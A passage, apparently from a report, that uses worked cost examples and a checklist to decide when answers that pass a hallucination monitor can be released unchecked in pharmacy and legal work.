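Once an operator knows how often the answers that pass a monitor are wrong, a simple rule can decide whether to release them without a check:

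release if error rate among passed answers × cost of an error < cost of a check

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model 100 questions about a common drug and 100 about a rare one. The model gets 5 wrong for the common drug and 50 wrong for the rare one. For both drugs, the monitor catches 71% of errors and flags 10% of right answers, the same rates as the best probe on HealthBench. Checking an answer costs $5 of the pharmacist's time and finds any error. An unchecked error costs $200 on average; most are harmless, but a few are very expensive. The costs and the model's error rates are invented.

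| | Common drug | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before monitoring | 5% | 50% |
| Answers that pass the monitor | 87 | 60 |
| Wrong answers among those that pass | 1.7% | 24% |
| Expected cost of releasing a passed answer | $3.34 | $49 |
| Cost of checking it | $5 | $5 |
| Decision | release | check |

The monitor is useful for the common drug. Without it, releasing an answer unchecked would have an expected cost of $10, so the pharmacist should check all 100 answers for $500. With it, the pharmacist checks only the 13 flagged answers, and the total expected cost, including missed errors, falls to about $355.

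For the rare drug, the pharmacist should check every answer, so the monitor saves nothing. Releasing the answers that pass the monitor without checking them would cost about $3,100 in total, compared with $500 for checking every answer. The monitor would have to catch 97.7% of errors, without raising more false alarms, before releasing them cost less than checking every answer. The earlier example with 2.4% and 47% showed the same pattern, but including costs lets us decide whether to rely on the monitor.

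Whether to check an answer depends on the cost of a check relative to the cost of an error. Here a check costs a fortieth as much as an error, so the highest acceptable error rate is 2.5%. If an error cost $1,000, the limit would be 0.5%, and the pharmacist should check the answers about the common drug too. The limit should also apply to answers just below the monitor's cut-off, which are riskier than the average answer that passes.

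Checks don't catch every error, so the left side of the rule should be multiplied by the share they would catch. If that share were only a tenth, a check would save an average of $4.87 per passed answer about the rare drug, less than its $5 cost. An operator following the rule would then release these answers unchecked, even though 24% of them are wrong. In that case, the operator should withhold the answer or ask an expert instead.

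It is hard to estimate how bad each kind of mistake is in practice. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) scored models on legal questions with a similar rule, but Demir knew of no study that had measured how bad wrong citations are compared with needless reviews. The models had to choose the holding for which a court had cited a case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a holding in 38% of these questions, and GPT-4o-mini in 86%.

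Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model is therefore worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. That is almost certainly true of court filings, though nobody knows the exact ratio. When Demir assumed that a wrong citation was ten times as bad, the best approach for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person.

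### A checklist before release

An operator in a specialist field should require the following before relying on a monitor:

1. Labels from the field. Staff should collect questions they really ask and grade the model's own answers to them. They should record "wrong" separately from "couldn't confirm", because combining the two teaches a probe to treat obscurity as error.

2. Results for each frequency band. The error rate among passed answers should be below the acceptable limit in every band where the operator plans to release answers unchecked. A small sample isn't enough. With a limit of 2.5%, it takes 119 passed answers without a single error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

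3. A popularity baseline. The monitor should beat page views or corpus counts within each band. It should also beat a rule that uses only the type of question, since such a rule nearly matched the leading method on RAGTruth.

4. A default for unseen entities. If a drug or case falls outside the tested bands, or nobody can estimate its exposure, the system should send the answer for checking even if the monitor gives it a low risk score. This includes drugs and rulings that are newer than the training text.

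5. Source checks for names, doses and citations. Software can compare names and codes with an official list, but the list must be current. In most of the tests by Born and colleagues, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes that models gave were real but withdrawn. A dose should match the official prescribing information for the same form of the drug and the same group of patients. For a citation, someone also has to read the source. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them a filing cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

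6. Human review where no source exists. If neither a search nor an official list can settle the answer, someone with expertise in the field should decide whether to use it, and should be free to reject it without proving it wrong.

Automated tools can help with the fifth step but can't replace the reader. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors in excerpts from legal briefs and in model-written case summaries. It caught 84% of the errors, but its published scores imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. It caught only 53% of wrong page references, partly because it couldn't access the page numbers. People who can't afford a commercial legal database also lack access to page numbers when they check a citation themselves.
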